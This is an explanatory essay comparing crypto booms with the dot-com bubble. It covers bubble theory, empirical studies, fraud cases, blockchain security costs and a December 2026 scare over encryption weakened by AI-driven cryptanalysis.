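The best reply to the sceptics is the one Andreessen made in 2014, that people once dismissed the internet too. Krugman, for example, predicted in 1998 that its effect on the economy would be no greater than the fax machine's. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a crypto advocacy group, testified alongside Roubini in 2018 and conceded that bitcoin wasn't perfect, but said email hadn't been perfect in 1972 either. Some people with less at stake have also thought it too soon to judge. Daniel quotes Ryan McInerney, then about to become Visa's chief executive, as saying in late 2022 that blockchains might become part of the payment system but that this was "yet to be seen".

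This reply is a good answer to anyone who argues that crypto has no use because they can't think of one, but it doesn't show that crypto will succeed. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new technologies succeed, and that people mock 9 of those 10 and 81 of the 90 failures. Of the 90 mocked technologies, 9 succeed, or 10%. That is the same rate as for all 100, so knowing that people mocked a technology doesn't help predict whether it will succeed. Mockery would be a good sign only if people mocked a larger share of future successes than of future failures.

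Crypto's critics also differ from the internet's early critics. Zawinski had helped to build a web browser, so nobody could accuse him of missing the point of the internet. Krugman answered the plea to "give it time" by pointing out that bitcoin was older than the iPad. The reply also doesn't address the claim about later buyers, since nobody in 1972 bought email hoping to sell it for more.

### The sceptics' positions in 2026

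Krugman has not changed his mind. In February 2026 he wrote that crypto has no fundamentals, only "vibes all the way down", and that 17 years of trying to make it work as money should be enough. But he said that nobody knew whether the price slump would last. Quinn and the 2022 signers as a group do not appear to have changed their verdicts either.

Roubini has partly changed his view. In his February column, he wrote that truly decentralized finance would never reach a large scale, and that 95% of "blockchain" money and services were blockchain in name only. That June he backed USAFi, a token representing the Atlas America Fund, a $17 million fund that holds US Treasury debt, gold and property investments. In Atlas Capital Team's *Roubini, Longtime Crypto Skeptic, Co-Authors Whitepaper* (2026), a press release from the company he co-founded, he said he had "moved from criticism to participation".

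Nouriel Roubini still thinks that bitcoin is neither a currency nor a good store of value, but he now finds the underlying technology more useful, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Crypto Critic Nouriel Roubini Finds a Use for the Blockchain* (2026). He has a financial interest in that view, as Andreessen Horowitz does in its own. His objection to unbacked coins doesn't apply to USAFi, which is backed by a fund. But the fund already trades on Nasdaq, so his old question about what a blockchain adds still applies. Atlas says investors outside the United States will be able to trade the token at any hour.

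## The case that both were the same kind of financial bubble

The optimists and the sceptics mostly argue about the technology, while others argue that the trading was alike. William Quinn partly agrees. He thinks the dot-com comparison is too flattering to crypto, but he explains both booms with the same theory, which he developed with John Turner.

### The bubble triangle

In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner compare a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and heat. The three sides of their "bubble triangle" are marketability, money and credit, and speculation.

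Marketability is how easily people can buy and sell an asset. It depends on whether trading is legal, whether people can buy a small piece of the asset, how many people trade it and how quickly it can change hands. Buyers also need money or credit, and low interest rates make borrowing cheap and give people little reason to keep money in the bank. Speculators buy only because they expect to sell for more. Their early profits attract more speculators, many of them novices who buy because the price is rising.

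Quinn and Turner think a bubble also needs a spark, which can be a new technology or a government policy. A technology can start a bubble when the firms that use it make unusually high profits. Their shares rise, traders buy in the hope of further gains, and new companies sell shares while prices are high. Nobody knows enough to value these companies accurately, so high prices can last for years. The bubble ends when money or new speculators run out, or when bad news makes people sell.

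Quinn and Turner define a bubble as a steep rise in price followed by a steep fall. They leave out fundamental value because people can argue about it endlessly. By their definition, the Nasdaq had one bubble and bitcoin has had at least four, so the interesting question is whether they had similar causes.

Quinn and Turner (2020) write in *The Dot-Com Bubble*, a chapter of the same book, that the dot-com boom had all three sides. New technology made trading easier, and many more companies listed their shares. Lending to share buyers rose sharply, and day traders, who buy and sell within hours, became common.

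Crypto was even easier to trade. Its exchanges never close, and customers can buy a tiny fraction of a coin on a phone. They could also borrow far more. Under American rules, investors generally have to put up at least half the price of shares they buy on credit, so the price has to halve before they lose their whole stake. Until July 2021, FTX customers could make bets about 100 times as large as their deposits, so a 1% move against them was enough to lose the whole deposit.

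The loose-money condition for a bubble fits some crypto booms better than others. US interest rates were near zero in 2020 and 2021, but they were at least 4% when bitcoin set its record in October 2025. The Federal Reserve's main rate also stayed at or above 4.75% during the dot-com boom, although Quinn and Turner describe money as loose then.

Crypto also had a source of money that the dot-com boom lacked. Quinn wrote that early in the 2020–21 boom he saw little interest from ordinary investors but a great many new tethers, the most widely used stablecoin. In *Is Bitcoin Really Untethered?* (2020), John Griffin and Amin Shams found that during the 2017 boom one large trader used tethers to buy bitcoin after its price fell, which pushed the price back up. They thought the pattern fitted tethers issued without dollar backing better than real customer demand. But Richard Lyons and Ganesh Viswanath-Natraj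 found no systematic evidence that issuing stablecoins moved crypto prices. If Griffin and Shams are right, part of the 2017 boom was closer to market manipulation than to the dot-com mania.

The dot-com and crypto booms are least alike in what started them. Bitcoin has no profits, so high profits can't have started its booms. Gerlach, Demos and Sornette (2019), in *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018*, link the boom that peaked in April 2013 to the euro crisis, when Cyprus took money from bank depositors and bitcoin looked like something no government could seize. They link the next boom, later that year, partly to new Chinese exchanges. They admit that the timing doesn't prove the cause, but neither event has much to do with a new technology earning money.

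A reviewer for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, thought that crypto showed all three sides of the triangle. It does, but the test is easy to pass. The triangle also fits the railway and housing bubbles. Quinn wrote in Financial History (2021) that all three conditions are present in the modern world, so people should expect bubbles often, and that the hard part is predicting the spark. When he used the triangle to look for crypto's closest historical parallel, he chose the Mississippi Bubble.

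### Companies that changed their names

Better evidence comes from companies that changed little besides their names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, the average abnormal return, meaning a share's gain beyond what would be expected from the market, was 74%. Companies gained about as much whether or not they did much business online.

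Cooper and colleagues found no later reversal and called the gain permanent. But these companies changed their names before the crash, while investors were still paying more and more for internet-related stocks. Rau's *Name Changes* describes a follow-up study in which companies that removed ".com" from their names after the crash had abnormal returns of 64% over 60 days.

Blockchain had a similar effect in 2017. American companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, on a form called an 8-K. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) examined each company's first 8-K that mentioned blockchain and separated companies that had a blockchain product from those with only a vague plan. The vague plans multiplied in the last three months of 2017, as bitcoin's price soared. Shares in the companies with vague plans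 rose in the first seven days after the filing, then fell back over the next month. The initial rise was larger when bitcoin was doing well.

Two other studies found the same pattern with different samples. *I Am a Blockchain Too* covers 713 announcements worldwide and reports an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day, with larger gains for small firms, American firms and speculative plans. Don Autore, Nicholas Clarke and Danling Jiang studied 207 American stocks, and CXO Advisory, a research-summary site, reports that they found a 15% gain followed by a 10% reversal within a month.

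The most famous case was Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a soft-drinks company. On 21 December 2017 it said it would rename itself Long Blockchain Corp. and look for blockchain businesses to invest in, while still selling iced tea and lemonade. Fortune's *This Iced Tea Company Pivoted to Blockchain* (2017) called such changes a near-daily phenomenon. The company's shares rose from $2.44 to as high as $9.49 and closed at $6.91, up 183% in a day. More than 15 million shares were traded, compared with the usual 170,000 or so.

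The blockchain business failed. The SEC delisted the stock three years later, after the company stopped filing reports, according to Newsday. In July 2021 the SEC (2021) charged three men with insider trading. It alleged that Eric Watson, who had helped plan the change, tipped off a friend, and that the tip reached a trader who made more than $160,000 by selling within two hours of the announcement.

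In both booms, investors clearly paid more for some companies' shares because of a word. The gains were much larger and longer-lasting for ".com", perhaps because investors were more sceptical the second time, but the samples also differ. Every company in the dot-com study changed its name, while most of the blockchain companies only announced a plan. The investors in both studies were buying shares on ordinary stock markets, so the studies show enthusiasm for crypto spreading to shares but not how people who bought coins behaved.

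### First-day gains

For coin buyers, the closest parallel is the initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. In its May 1999 IPO, the online toy shop eToys sold shares at $20, and they closed that day at about $76. This made eToys worth more than Toys "R" Us, although Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch point out in *Bubbles and Crashes* that Toys "R" Us took in as much on a single day of 1999 as eToys did all year. The jump enriched whoever got shares at $20, but eToys received only the offer price, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

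Alexander Ljungqvist and William Wilhelm (2003), in *IPO Pricing in the Dot-com Bubble*, found that the average first-day gain on an IPO rose from about 17% in 1996 to 73% in 1999. For internet companies it averaged 89% over 1999 and 2000. They attributed part of the increase to changes in owners' incentives rather than mania. Chief executives and early backers owned smaller stakes than before and sold fewer of their own shares in the offering, so they had less reason to press the bank for a higher price. After accounting for such changes, they found 1999 and 2000 much less unusual.

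In *Digital Tulips?* (2021), Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky studied about 4,000 completed and planned initial coin offerings. Tokens that reached an exchange gained an average of 179% from the sale price to the first market price, over an average of 16 days. Many tokens never reached an exchange. The average return was 82% after they counted tokens not listed within 60 days as total losses and subtracted the general rise in crypto prices.

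The ICO figure is close to the 89% for internet IPOs, but partly by coincidence. The IPO figure covers one day and only companies that listed, while the ICO figure covers about two weeks and includes offerings that failed to list. Benedetti and Kostovetsky also thought the gains might be a fair reward for risk, because buyers were paying for unfinished products in an almost unregulated market.

The risk was high. Benedetti and Kostovetsky found that only about 44% of projects were still posting on Twitter 120 days after their sales ended. The share was 84% for projects whose tokens had reached an exchange, but only 17% for those that had neither reached an exchange nor reported raising money. A silent Twitter account is an imperfect sign of failure, though a start-up that has just asked the public for money has a strong reason to keep posting. Internet companies also failed in large numbers,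 but seldom within four months of going public.

### Who bought and who sold

The two booms had different buyers, at least until recently. In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, John Griffin, Jeffrey Harris, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu (2011) studied who bought technology shares from 1997 to March 2000, when prices rose more than fivefold. Institutions such as mutual funds and hedge funds bought more of the newly available shares than individuals did. When prices then began to fall, institutions sold heavily while individuals, especially customers of cheap online brokers, bought faster.

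Griffin and colleagues concluded that professionals had "ridden" the bubble, buying shares they thought were overpriced in the hope of selling before others did. Quinn's article in Financial History gives an earlier example from Japan. In a 1989 survey, when the country's stock market was at its peak, 39% of Japanese institutional investors were advising clients to buy shares even though they expected prices to fall in the long run.

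Crypto began with individuals. In a 2022 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, Raphael Auer, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues tracked the use of crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from 2015 to 2022. When bitcoin's price rose, new users followed, and about 40% of them were men under 35. To check that the price was attracting users rather than the reverse, Auer and colleagues looked at two events that moved the price for reasons unrelated to new users: China's crackdown on mining in 2021 and unrest in Kazakhstan, then a major mining country, in early 2022. New users responded to the price changes in both cases.

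Auer and colleagues estimated in 2022, when bitcoin was near its low, that about three-quarters of app users had lost money on it. The estimate is rough because they knew when people used the apps but not what each person had paid. Anyone who bought before the estimate and held until October 2025 would have made a profit, though people who buy because a price is rising often sell when it falls.

The two episodes look more alike in who sold than in who bought. In a 2023 bulletin from the same bank, Cornelli and colleagues found that the largest bitcoin holders reduced their holdings after Terra and FTX collapsed in 2022, while smaller investors bought. Large investors therefore sold to small ones in both crashes. Institutions have also played a larger part in crypto since January 2024, when American regulators allowed funds that hold bitcoin to trade on ordinary stock exchanges. The contrast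 with the dot-com boom's buyers is therefore much weaker for the 2025 peak than for the 2017 and 2021 peaks.

### Betting against the boom

Professionals who thought internet shares were too expensive could have bet against them by short selling. A short seller borrows an asset, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. Quinn and Turner explain that this is more dangerous than buying, because a buyer can lose only the purchase price, while a short seller's losses have no limit if the price keeps rising. A sceptic who sold one bitcoin short for about $1,000 at the start of 2017 would have been down more than $18,000 by the December peak. Even at the bottom of the crash a year later, buying the coin back would have cost $3,185, so the sceptic would still have lost money.

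Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, argued that limits on short selling helped to inflate the dot-com bubble. Borrowing internet shares was difficult and expensive, so pessimists stayed out and optimists set the price. Company insiders had usually agreed to a "lockup", which barred them from selling for some months after an IPO. When the lockups ended, insiders who thought the price too high could sell without having to borrow shares. Ofek and Richardson found that internet shares then underperformed the market by as much as 33% over the long run, and argued that an unprecedented wave of expiring lockups burst the bubble.

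Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz challenged this in 2006. They studied prices from the peak of the dot-com boom for options, which are contracts that let people buy or sell shares at a set price. They found that ordinary investors could have used options to bet against internet shares cheaply, which suggests that pessimists stayed out for other reasons.

Something similar happened in crypto in 2017. Two Chicago exchanges, CBOE and CME, launched bitcoin futures that December, giving investors a regulated way to bet on a fall, and the price peaked within a day of CME's contract opening. Galina Hale and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco argued in 2018 that the timing was not a coincidence. But futures were widely available throughout the booms that peaked in 2021 and 2025, and bitcoin still rose several-fold and crashed, so a lack of ways to bet against it can't be the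 main reason for crypto's bubbles.

### Debt and fraud

In *Crypto vs. Dot-Com* (2023), Charles Pahud de Mortanges, an emeritus professor at the University of Liège, thinks the two were alike only in the excitement about a new technology. He blames the dot-com crash on overpriced shares, companies without profits and a weak economy, and crypto's 2022 crash on a rapid rise and sudden drop, made worse by bankruptcies and fraud. But a rapid rise and sudden drop describes a crash without explaining it, and the causes he gives for the dot-com crash would apply to crypto too, since most tokens were expensive and earned nothing.

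He has a better point about the bankruptcies, which were linked, and in this respect the crypto crash was more like a banking panic. The hedge fund Three Arrows Capital could not repay its lenders, and the lenders Celsius, Voyager, BlockFi and Genesis all went bankrupt too. These lenders had promised high returns to customers who deposited coins, then lent the deposits to one another and to traders. When coin prices fell, the collateral became worth less than the loans. Most dot-coms had raised money by selling shares, which they never had to repay. When Pets.com closed, its shareholders lost their money, but its failure didn't bring down a chain of lenders.

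The telecom companies of the dot-com era, including WorldCom, borrowed heavily. WorldCom recorded running costs as long-term investments, which made its profits look far larger than they were. The fraud came to about $11 billion, and WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002. Its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, received a 25-year prison sentence in 2005.

The collapse of Terra's stablecoin and its sister token Luna cost holders about $40 billion in May 2022. Terra's co-founder, Do Kwon, had told investors that an algorithm restored the stablecoin's price after it slipped in 2021, but a trading firm had secretly bought the tokens to prop it up. Kwon pleaded guilty in 2025 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. At FTX, founder Sam Bankman-Fried took customers' deposits to cover the debts and investments of a trading firm he also owned. The judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7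 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. In March 2024 he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years, the same term WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers received.

The FTX and WorldCom frauds involved comparable sums, but Bankman-Fried's was closer to theft. Ebbers misled people who had chosen to invest in WorldCom, while most of FTX's victims thought they were only storing money there. FTX's bankruptcy later recovered enough to repay most customers, but at November 2022 prices, when bitcoin was near its low.

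A few large cases don't show how common fraud was. The advisory firm Satis Group estimated in 2018 that about 80% of ICOs were scams, but that these scams attracted only 11% of the money. Either number could support a comparison with the dot-com boom, so it matters whether people are counting projects or dollars.

### Morgan Stanley's chart

In March 2018 the bank Morgan Stanley told clients that bitcoin was following the Nasdaq's dot-com path, only 15 times faster. According to *How the Bitcoin Bubble Is Mirroring the Dot-Com One* (Morris, 2018), bitcoin had been through four falls of 45% to 50%, with rebounds averaging 47%, while the Nasdaq had five falls from 2000 averaging 44%, with rebounds averaging 40%. Trading volumes also looked similar.

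Morris describes bitcoin falls from its whole history but Nasdaq falls from a single crash. Bitcoin's history also includes falls of 93% and 85%, so the match between the two sets of falls depends on how an analyst divides a long decline into shorter ones.

Later prices give a fairer test. The Nasdaq took 943 days to fall from its peak to its low and 181 months to regain its peak. At 15 times that speed, bitcoin would have reached its low after 63 days, in mid-February 2018, a month before Morgan Stanley's note, and regained its peak about 12 months after setting it. Instead, bitcoin was at its low of $3,185 after 12 months and regained its peak after about 36. It was roughly 2.6 times as fast as the Nasdaq on the way down and 5 times as fast over the whole cycle. A client who took the chart to mean that the worst was over and bought at about $8,900 would have lost 64% by December.

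The chart did get the depth of the fall roughly right. By September 2018 an index of ten large cryptocurrencies had lost 80% since January, more than the 78% the Nasdaq lost in the dot-com crash, according to Fortune's *Is Bitcoin the New Pets.com?* (2018).

Matching two charts proves very little, because the analyst can usually choose the starting dates and stretch both axes until the lines meet. Most booms that end in crashes also have a similar shape. A chart that circulated in February 2014 laid the recent path of the Dow Jones index over its path before the 1929 crash. The lines matched closely, but no crash followed. A match would be good evidence only if somebody fixed the scale in advance and later prices continued to match.

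### Statistical tests for bubbles

Economists have more careful methods, which look for explosive prices. The basic test estimates how today's price change depends on yesterday's price:

change in price = *α* + *β* × (yesterday's price) + adjustments for recent changes + noise

If *β* is zero, the price's current level doesn't help predict its next move. If *β* is clearly above zero, the price tends to rise by more the higher it already is. For example, with a *β* of 0.02 and *α* set to zero, a price of 100 tends to rise by 2 the next day and a price of 200 by 4. Researchers repeat the test as new prices arrive and date the start of a bubble to when the result first passes a threshold.

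Sarkar and Wells (2026) applied one version of this test to both markets in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, a study mainly of AI-related shares. They adjusted the test for changing volatility because wild swings can distort the results of the standard version, which also misdated the crypto bubbles. They dated the Nasdaq bubble from April 1995 to September 2000, and the bitcoin and ether bubbles from January to June 2021. By this test, both markets had bubbles, but the Nasdaq's lasted more than ten times as long.

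Sarkar and Wells's method allows only one bubble in each series, so their results can't show that bitcoin's other booms were different. Gerlach and colleagues instead looked for prices whose percentage growth kept speeding up. They found three long bitcoin bubbles between 2012 and early 2018, with gains of about 1,400% to 5,200%, and eight short ones. A short bubble needed a rise of only 25% over at least 30 days, which is not remarkable for bitcoin. Bianchetti, Ricci and Scaringi (2017), in *Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?*, used both kinds of test, and one test found a bitcoin bubble that began in May 2017 and was still going when their data ended in January 2018.

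The dates also suggest that the tests are of little help to investors. Bitcoin reached a new record in November 2021, five months after Sarkar and Wells date the end of its bubble. The Nasdaq has never fallen back to its level in April 1995, when they date the start of its bubble, so someone who bought then would have been ahead even at the bottom of the crash. Quinn points out in Financial History that people who bought Netscape at its first-day closing price in August 1995, when newspapers were mocking its investors, earned 35% a year if they held it until AOL bought the company in 1999.

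Prices can grow explosively without a bubble. Gerlach and colleagues warn that diagnosing a bubble depends on a model of normal growth, and that using the wrong model can lead to a false diagnosis. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) makes the related point that a young technology's profits may themselves be growing explosively.

Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu (2011), whose test Sarkar and Wells adapted, checked this for the Nasdaq by running the same test on dividends, the profits that companies pay out to shareholders. They found that prices had been explosive while dividends had not. Nobody can run that check on bitcoin, which pays no dividends.

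## What blockchains can do, at what cost, and how secure they are

Whether blockchains will matter as much as the internet did depends on what each technology makes possible, what it costs to run, and whether it stays safe as more people rely on it. Similar price charts for dot-com stocks and cryptocurrencies can't show this.

### What was new in each

The internet made it cheap to move information. Telephone networks reserved a line for each call, while the internet splits messages into small packets that share lines with other traffic. The price of carrying data fell as more people joined, because carriers spread the cost of their cables over more traffic and better equipment sent more data through the same fiber. William Norton, a consultant who tracked the wholesale price of internet capacity, recorded a fall from about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 to 63 cents in 2015.

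A blockchain lets strangers settle who owns what without appointing anyone to keep the record. It is a poor way to move or store information, because thousands of computers each keep a full copy. The economist Eric Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, calls the new kind of trust that blockchains provide "undeniably ingenious", although most of his article is about its cost.

The chain of blocks is older than bitcoin. Budish traces it to work that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published in 1991. A company can keep such a record on its own computers, and Satoshi Nakamoto's contribution was a way to keep one without a company in charge. Many bitcoin users still rely on companies, though. Budish cites a study by Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar, who found that about 75% of bitcoin's transaction volume since 2015 involved exchanges or similar businesses, whose customers have to trust them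 much as they would trust a bank.

### Double spending

Someone who emails a photograph keeps a copy, but money would not work if people could keep what they spent. Suppose Ana signs a message that pays Ben a hundredth of a bitcoin, then signs another that sends the same hundredth to a second address of her own. Both signatures are valid, so Ben needs to know which message counts. This is the double-spending problem.

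A bank solves it by keeping one list and refusing the later payment. Without a bank, computers around the world may receive the two messages in different orders. They can't simply vote on it either, because a cheat could set up a million fake computers. Proof of work makes each vote cost electricity. It works like this:

1. Ana's two messages spread across the network. Each miner normally keeps the one it hears first and rejects the other.
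2. A miner finds a valid block, which can contain only one of the two payments.
3. Other miners check the block and start building on it, because a block that the rest of the network rejects earns nothing.
4. Sometimes two miners finish at about the same time and the record splits. Everyone then adopts whichever branch soon has more work behind it, and the miner on the losing branch gets no reward, as *Multiscale characteristics of the emerging global cryptocurrency market* (2020) explains.
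5. Each new block on top of Ben's payment makes the payment harder to undo.

To cheat Ben, Ana would have to build a rival branch in secret, wait until he had handed over the goods, and then publish a branch with more work than the public one. In a 2008 paper, Nakamoto calculated her chances. With 10% of the network's computing power, she would succeed about 20% of the time if Ben waited for one block, and about 0.02% of the time if he waited for six. With 30%, she would still succeed about 4% of the time if he waited for ten, and with more than half, she would always succeed eventually.

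Those odds leave out the costs and gains of cheating. Bissias, Levine and colleagues (2016) included them in *An Analysis of Attacks on Blockchain Consensus*, and allowed for an attacker who cheats several merchants at once. They found that waiting for one block protects a merchant from an attacker with 10% of the mining power only if the goods at risk are worth less than 100 bitcoins in total.

A majority attacker still can't spend other people's coins, because that requires their private keys. The attacker can reverse their own payments and keep other people's out of the record. Smaller networks have been attacked this way. In 2018 attackers took about $18 million from exchanges by reversing payments on Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of bitcoin, and Ethereum Classic suffered three majority attacks in August 2020. Nobody has carried out a majority attack on bitcoin in its almost 18 years of operation.

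### Budish's result

Nakamoto showed that bitcoin is safe as long as honest miners have most of the computing power. In *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, a 2018 working paper that became the 2025 article, Budish asked what it would cost someone to get more computing power than the honest miners.

Let *N* be the number of mining machines, *c* the cost of running one for the time it takes to make a block, and *P* the payment for a block. If miners as a group spend less than *P*, mining is profitable and more people join. If they spend more, some leave. Competition therefore drives their spending to

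*N* × *c* = *P*

An attacker needs slightly more machines than all the honest miners together, and so spends about *N* × *c* per block. Let *A* be the effective length of the attack in blocks, after allowing for any block payments the attacker collects along the way, and let *V* be the prize. The attack doesn't pay if

*A* × *N* × *c* > *V*

Replacing *N* × *c* with *P* gives

*P* > *V* / *A*

The payment for every block has to be larger than the prize for an attack divided by the length of the attack. If the prize doubles, the minimum payment doubles too.

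At the price of 6 December 2026, about $46,000, the 3.125 new bitcoins in each block were worth about $144,000. If an attack has an effective length of ten blocks, and ignoring fees, this payment deters only attacks that would gain the attacker less than about $1.4 million. To deter an attack that would gain $1 billion, the network would have to pay miners $100 million per block. At about 52,560 blocks a year, this would cost $5.3 trillion a year, about a sixth of annual US output. Deterring a $25 billion attack would cost about $131 trillion a year, more than the whole world produces.

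Ten blocks is an illustration, and sellers can raise the figure by waiting longer before they hand anything over. If an attack had to last 100 blocks, or about 17 hours, the block payments would deter attacks with a prize of up to about $14 million. The prize is also much smaller than the value of all bitcoins, because attackers can only reverse their own payments. But an attack could cost less than in the example. Budish points out that a successful attacker also collects the block payments, so under ideal conditions the net cost is zero. *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (2023) argues that the cost can even be negative, since honest miners lose money and quit.

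Budish compares bitcoin to a bank that relies only on guards. A normal bank needs only a few guards because robbers also risk arrest and prison. The same police force protects every bank in town, and the threat of prison deters would-be robbers without a trial. Bitcoin has no police or courts, so it always needs enough guards to outnumber any gang. It uses the same number of guards for a $10 payment as for a $10 million one.

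The internet became cheaper to use as it grew, but Budish argues that a blockchain's security costs more as people trust it with more value. That is a serious difference between the two technologies, though his argument applies to blockchains that are secured without help from the law. He presents it as an "if-then" claim about what would happen if this kind of trust became much more important than it is now.

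The dollar value of this protection also rises and falls with bitcoin's price. At the October 2025 record, the same ten-block example would have deterred an attack with a prize of about $3.9 million. The protection has stayed at about 31 bitcoins, but it will halve when the block reward next halves, in 2028, unless fees make up the difference.

### Would attackers ruin themselves?

The natural reply is that a successful attack would destroy the attacker's own investment. Bitcoin miners use specialized machines that are useless for anything else, so if an attack wrecked confidence in bitcoin, the attacker would lose nearly all the machines' value as well as the money spent on electricity. Budish accepts that this could explain why nobody has attacked bitcoin. He estimates that this potential loss makes an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive, which would make bitcoin's security cheaper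 than many ordinary financial transactions.

He responds by asking how the attacker would lose the money. The price of bitcoin could collapse, but a system that is safe only because an attack would destroy it is not very reassuring. It is also vulnerable to sabotage by someone who wants a collapse, such as a hostile government or a trader who has bet on a fall. Courts could punish the attacker, but then bitcoin would depend on the legal system it was supposed to do without.

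The network could also confiscate the attacker's stake automatically. Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden studied whether it could do so without hurting honest participants in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024). In the 2025 article, Budish summarizes their finding that this is impossible for a broad class of systems that includes bitcoin, and possible for some others, including Ethereum, only under strong assumptions.

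Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022. Under proof of stake, people called validators lock up coins to take part and can lose them for breaking the rules. The change cut Ethereum's electricity use by more than 99%, but securing the network still costs money because validators want payment for tying up their coins. *Pravuil* (2021), a proposal for a different kind of blockchain, cites a study that found open proof-of-stake networks cost as much to secure as proof-of-work networks, with locked-up money in place of electricity.

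The evidence so far fits both sides. Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic could be mined with ordinary graphics cards, so attackers could rent computing power without putting their own machines at risk, and both networks were attacked. Bitcoin's mining machines have no other use, and nobody has attacked it this way. But Ethereum Classic's price did not collapse after the 2020 attacks, which weakens the idea that attackers always ruin themselves. The better evidence for bitcoin is from December 2026, when its price fell by about a quarter in a week on fears about its security, although nothing was stolen from the network. A real attack would presumably do more damage, which supports both the reply that attackers would ruin the value of their own machines and Budish's worry about collapse.

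### Capacity and fees

Bitcoin handles about five transactions a second on average, according to *Multiscale characteristics of the emerging global cryptocurrency market*. At that rate, it would take about 50 years for everyone on Earth to make one payment. Visa handled about 7,400 a second in its 2024 financial year.

Bitcoin can process only a limited number of payments because its software deliberately caps the size of each block. From 2015 to 2017, users fought over whether to raise the cap. Larger blocks would hold more payments, but they would make it more expensive for ordinary people to keep a full copy of the record and check the miners' work. One side left in August 2017 and started Bitcoin Cash, which has larger blocks. Bitcoin raised its own cap modestly the same month and has not raised it since.

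Because space is scarce, payers bid for it. The fee depends on how much data a payment takes up, so sending $10 can cost as much as sending $10 million. The average fee passed $50 in December 2017 and $60 in April 2021, when the network was busy. In quieter periods, such as most of 2025, it was around a dollar or less. Even these lower fees rule out the tiny payments for single news articles that Marc Andreessen expected in 2014, at least on bitcoin's main network. The network suits large payments much better, since a card company charging 2% would take $20,000 from a $1 million payment.

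Low fees are good for users but don't raise enough to pay for bitcoin's security. At five transactions a second, a block holds about 3,000 payments, and each would need a fee of about $48, at the price of 6 December 2026, to replace the 3.125 new bitcoins that miners receive per block. Holders now cover that cost without noticing, because the new coins dilute existing ones by about 0.8% a year. As the reward keeps halving, total fees will have to rise, bitcoin's price will have to be much higher, or the network will be less secure.

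Newer blockchains are much faster. Solana, which launched in 2020, handles roughly a thousand user transactions a second, for a basic fee of well under a cent each. It does this by requiring powerful computers with fast connections, so fewer people can afford to help run it. It has also stopped completely several times, including for about five hours in February 2024, when its validators had to agree on a restart.

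Ethereum itself handles a few dozen transactions a second and relies on add-on networks called rollups for most of its growth. A rollup's operator collects payments, works out the results on its own computers, and posts a compressed record to Ethereum. Since an upgrade in March 2024 made that record much cheaper to post, a payment on a rollup has usually cost a few cents or less. But a single operator usually decides which payments go through and in what order. In June 2024 the company behind Linea, one of the larger rollups, halted it to limit the damage from a hack.

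Bitcoin's main add-on, the Lightning Network, works more like a bar tab. Two people lock coins in a shared account on the blockchain, then swap signed updates of how much each is owed. They can make thousands of payments this way and record only the final balance. People without a shared account can pay each other through intermediaries linked by shared accounts. Opening or closing an account still takes an ordinary bitcoin transaction, and somebody has to lock up the money in advance. The network has held only a few thousand bitcoins.

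In 2018 Fred Wilson was waiting for a network that no one controls but that could work as fast as a system of cash machines. Several networks are now fast enough for many everyday uses, so slow technology is a weaker excuse than it was then. They have mostly become fast by giving fewer people more control. Users who only want cheap payments may not mind, but this makes a blockchain less different from a well-run database.

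### The encryption scare of December 2026

Proof of work determines the order of payments, while digital signatures use separate mathematics to establish who owns the coins. In December 2026, investors began to doubt the mathematics behind these signatures.

Rumors had already spread online that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. At the start of the week of 30 November, the AI company Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of the newest encryption standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the method broke neither standard in practice but left Anthropic somewhat less confident in their long-term security.

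The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, then issued a different warning on Wednesday 2 December. It told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. These machines could one day solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Cloudflare, backed the call for faster upgrades.

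The agencies did not name the weakened methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA guidance told operators to remove several methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. That list may not show which ones were weakened, because the guidance did not describe them as broken and the NSA does not currently approve any of them for such systems. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which would include Bitcoin's signatures.

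Tsai also quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit curve, though not one that he listed. He based his inference on public documents, and neither the government nor the AI companies have confirmed it.

Bitcoin fell about 14% on Thursday 3 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Hits Two-Year Low* (2026). That day, four wallets untouched since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets encryption standards, said it was still confident in its post-quantum methods and urged organizations to adopt them faster. Selling grew heavier on Friday evening, and the price fell below $41,000 early on Saturday 5 December.

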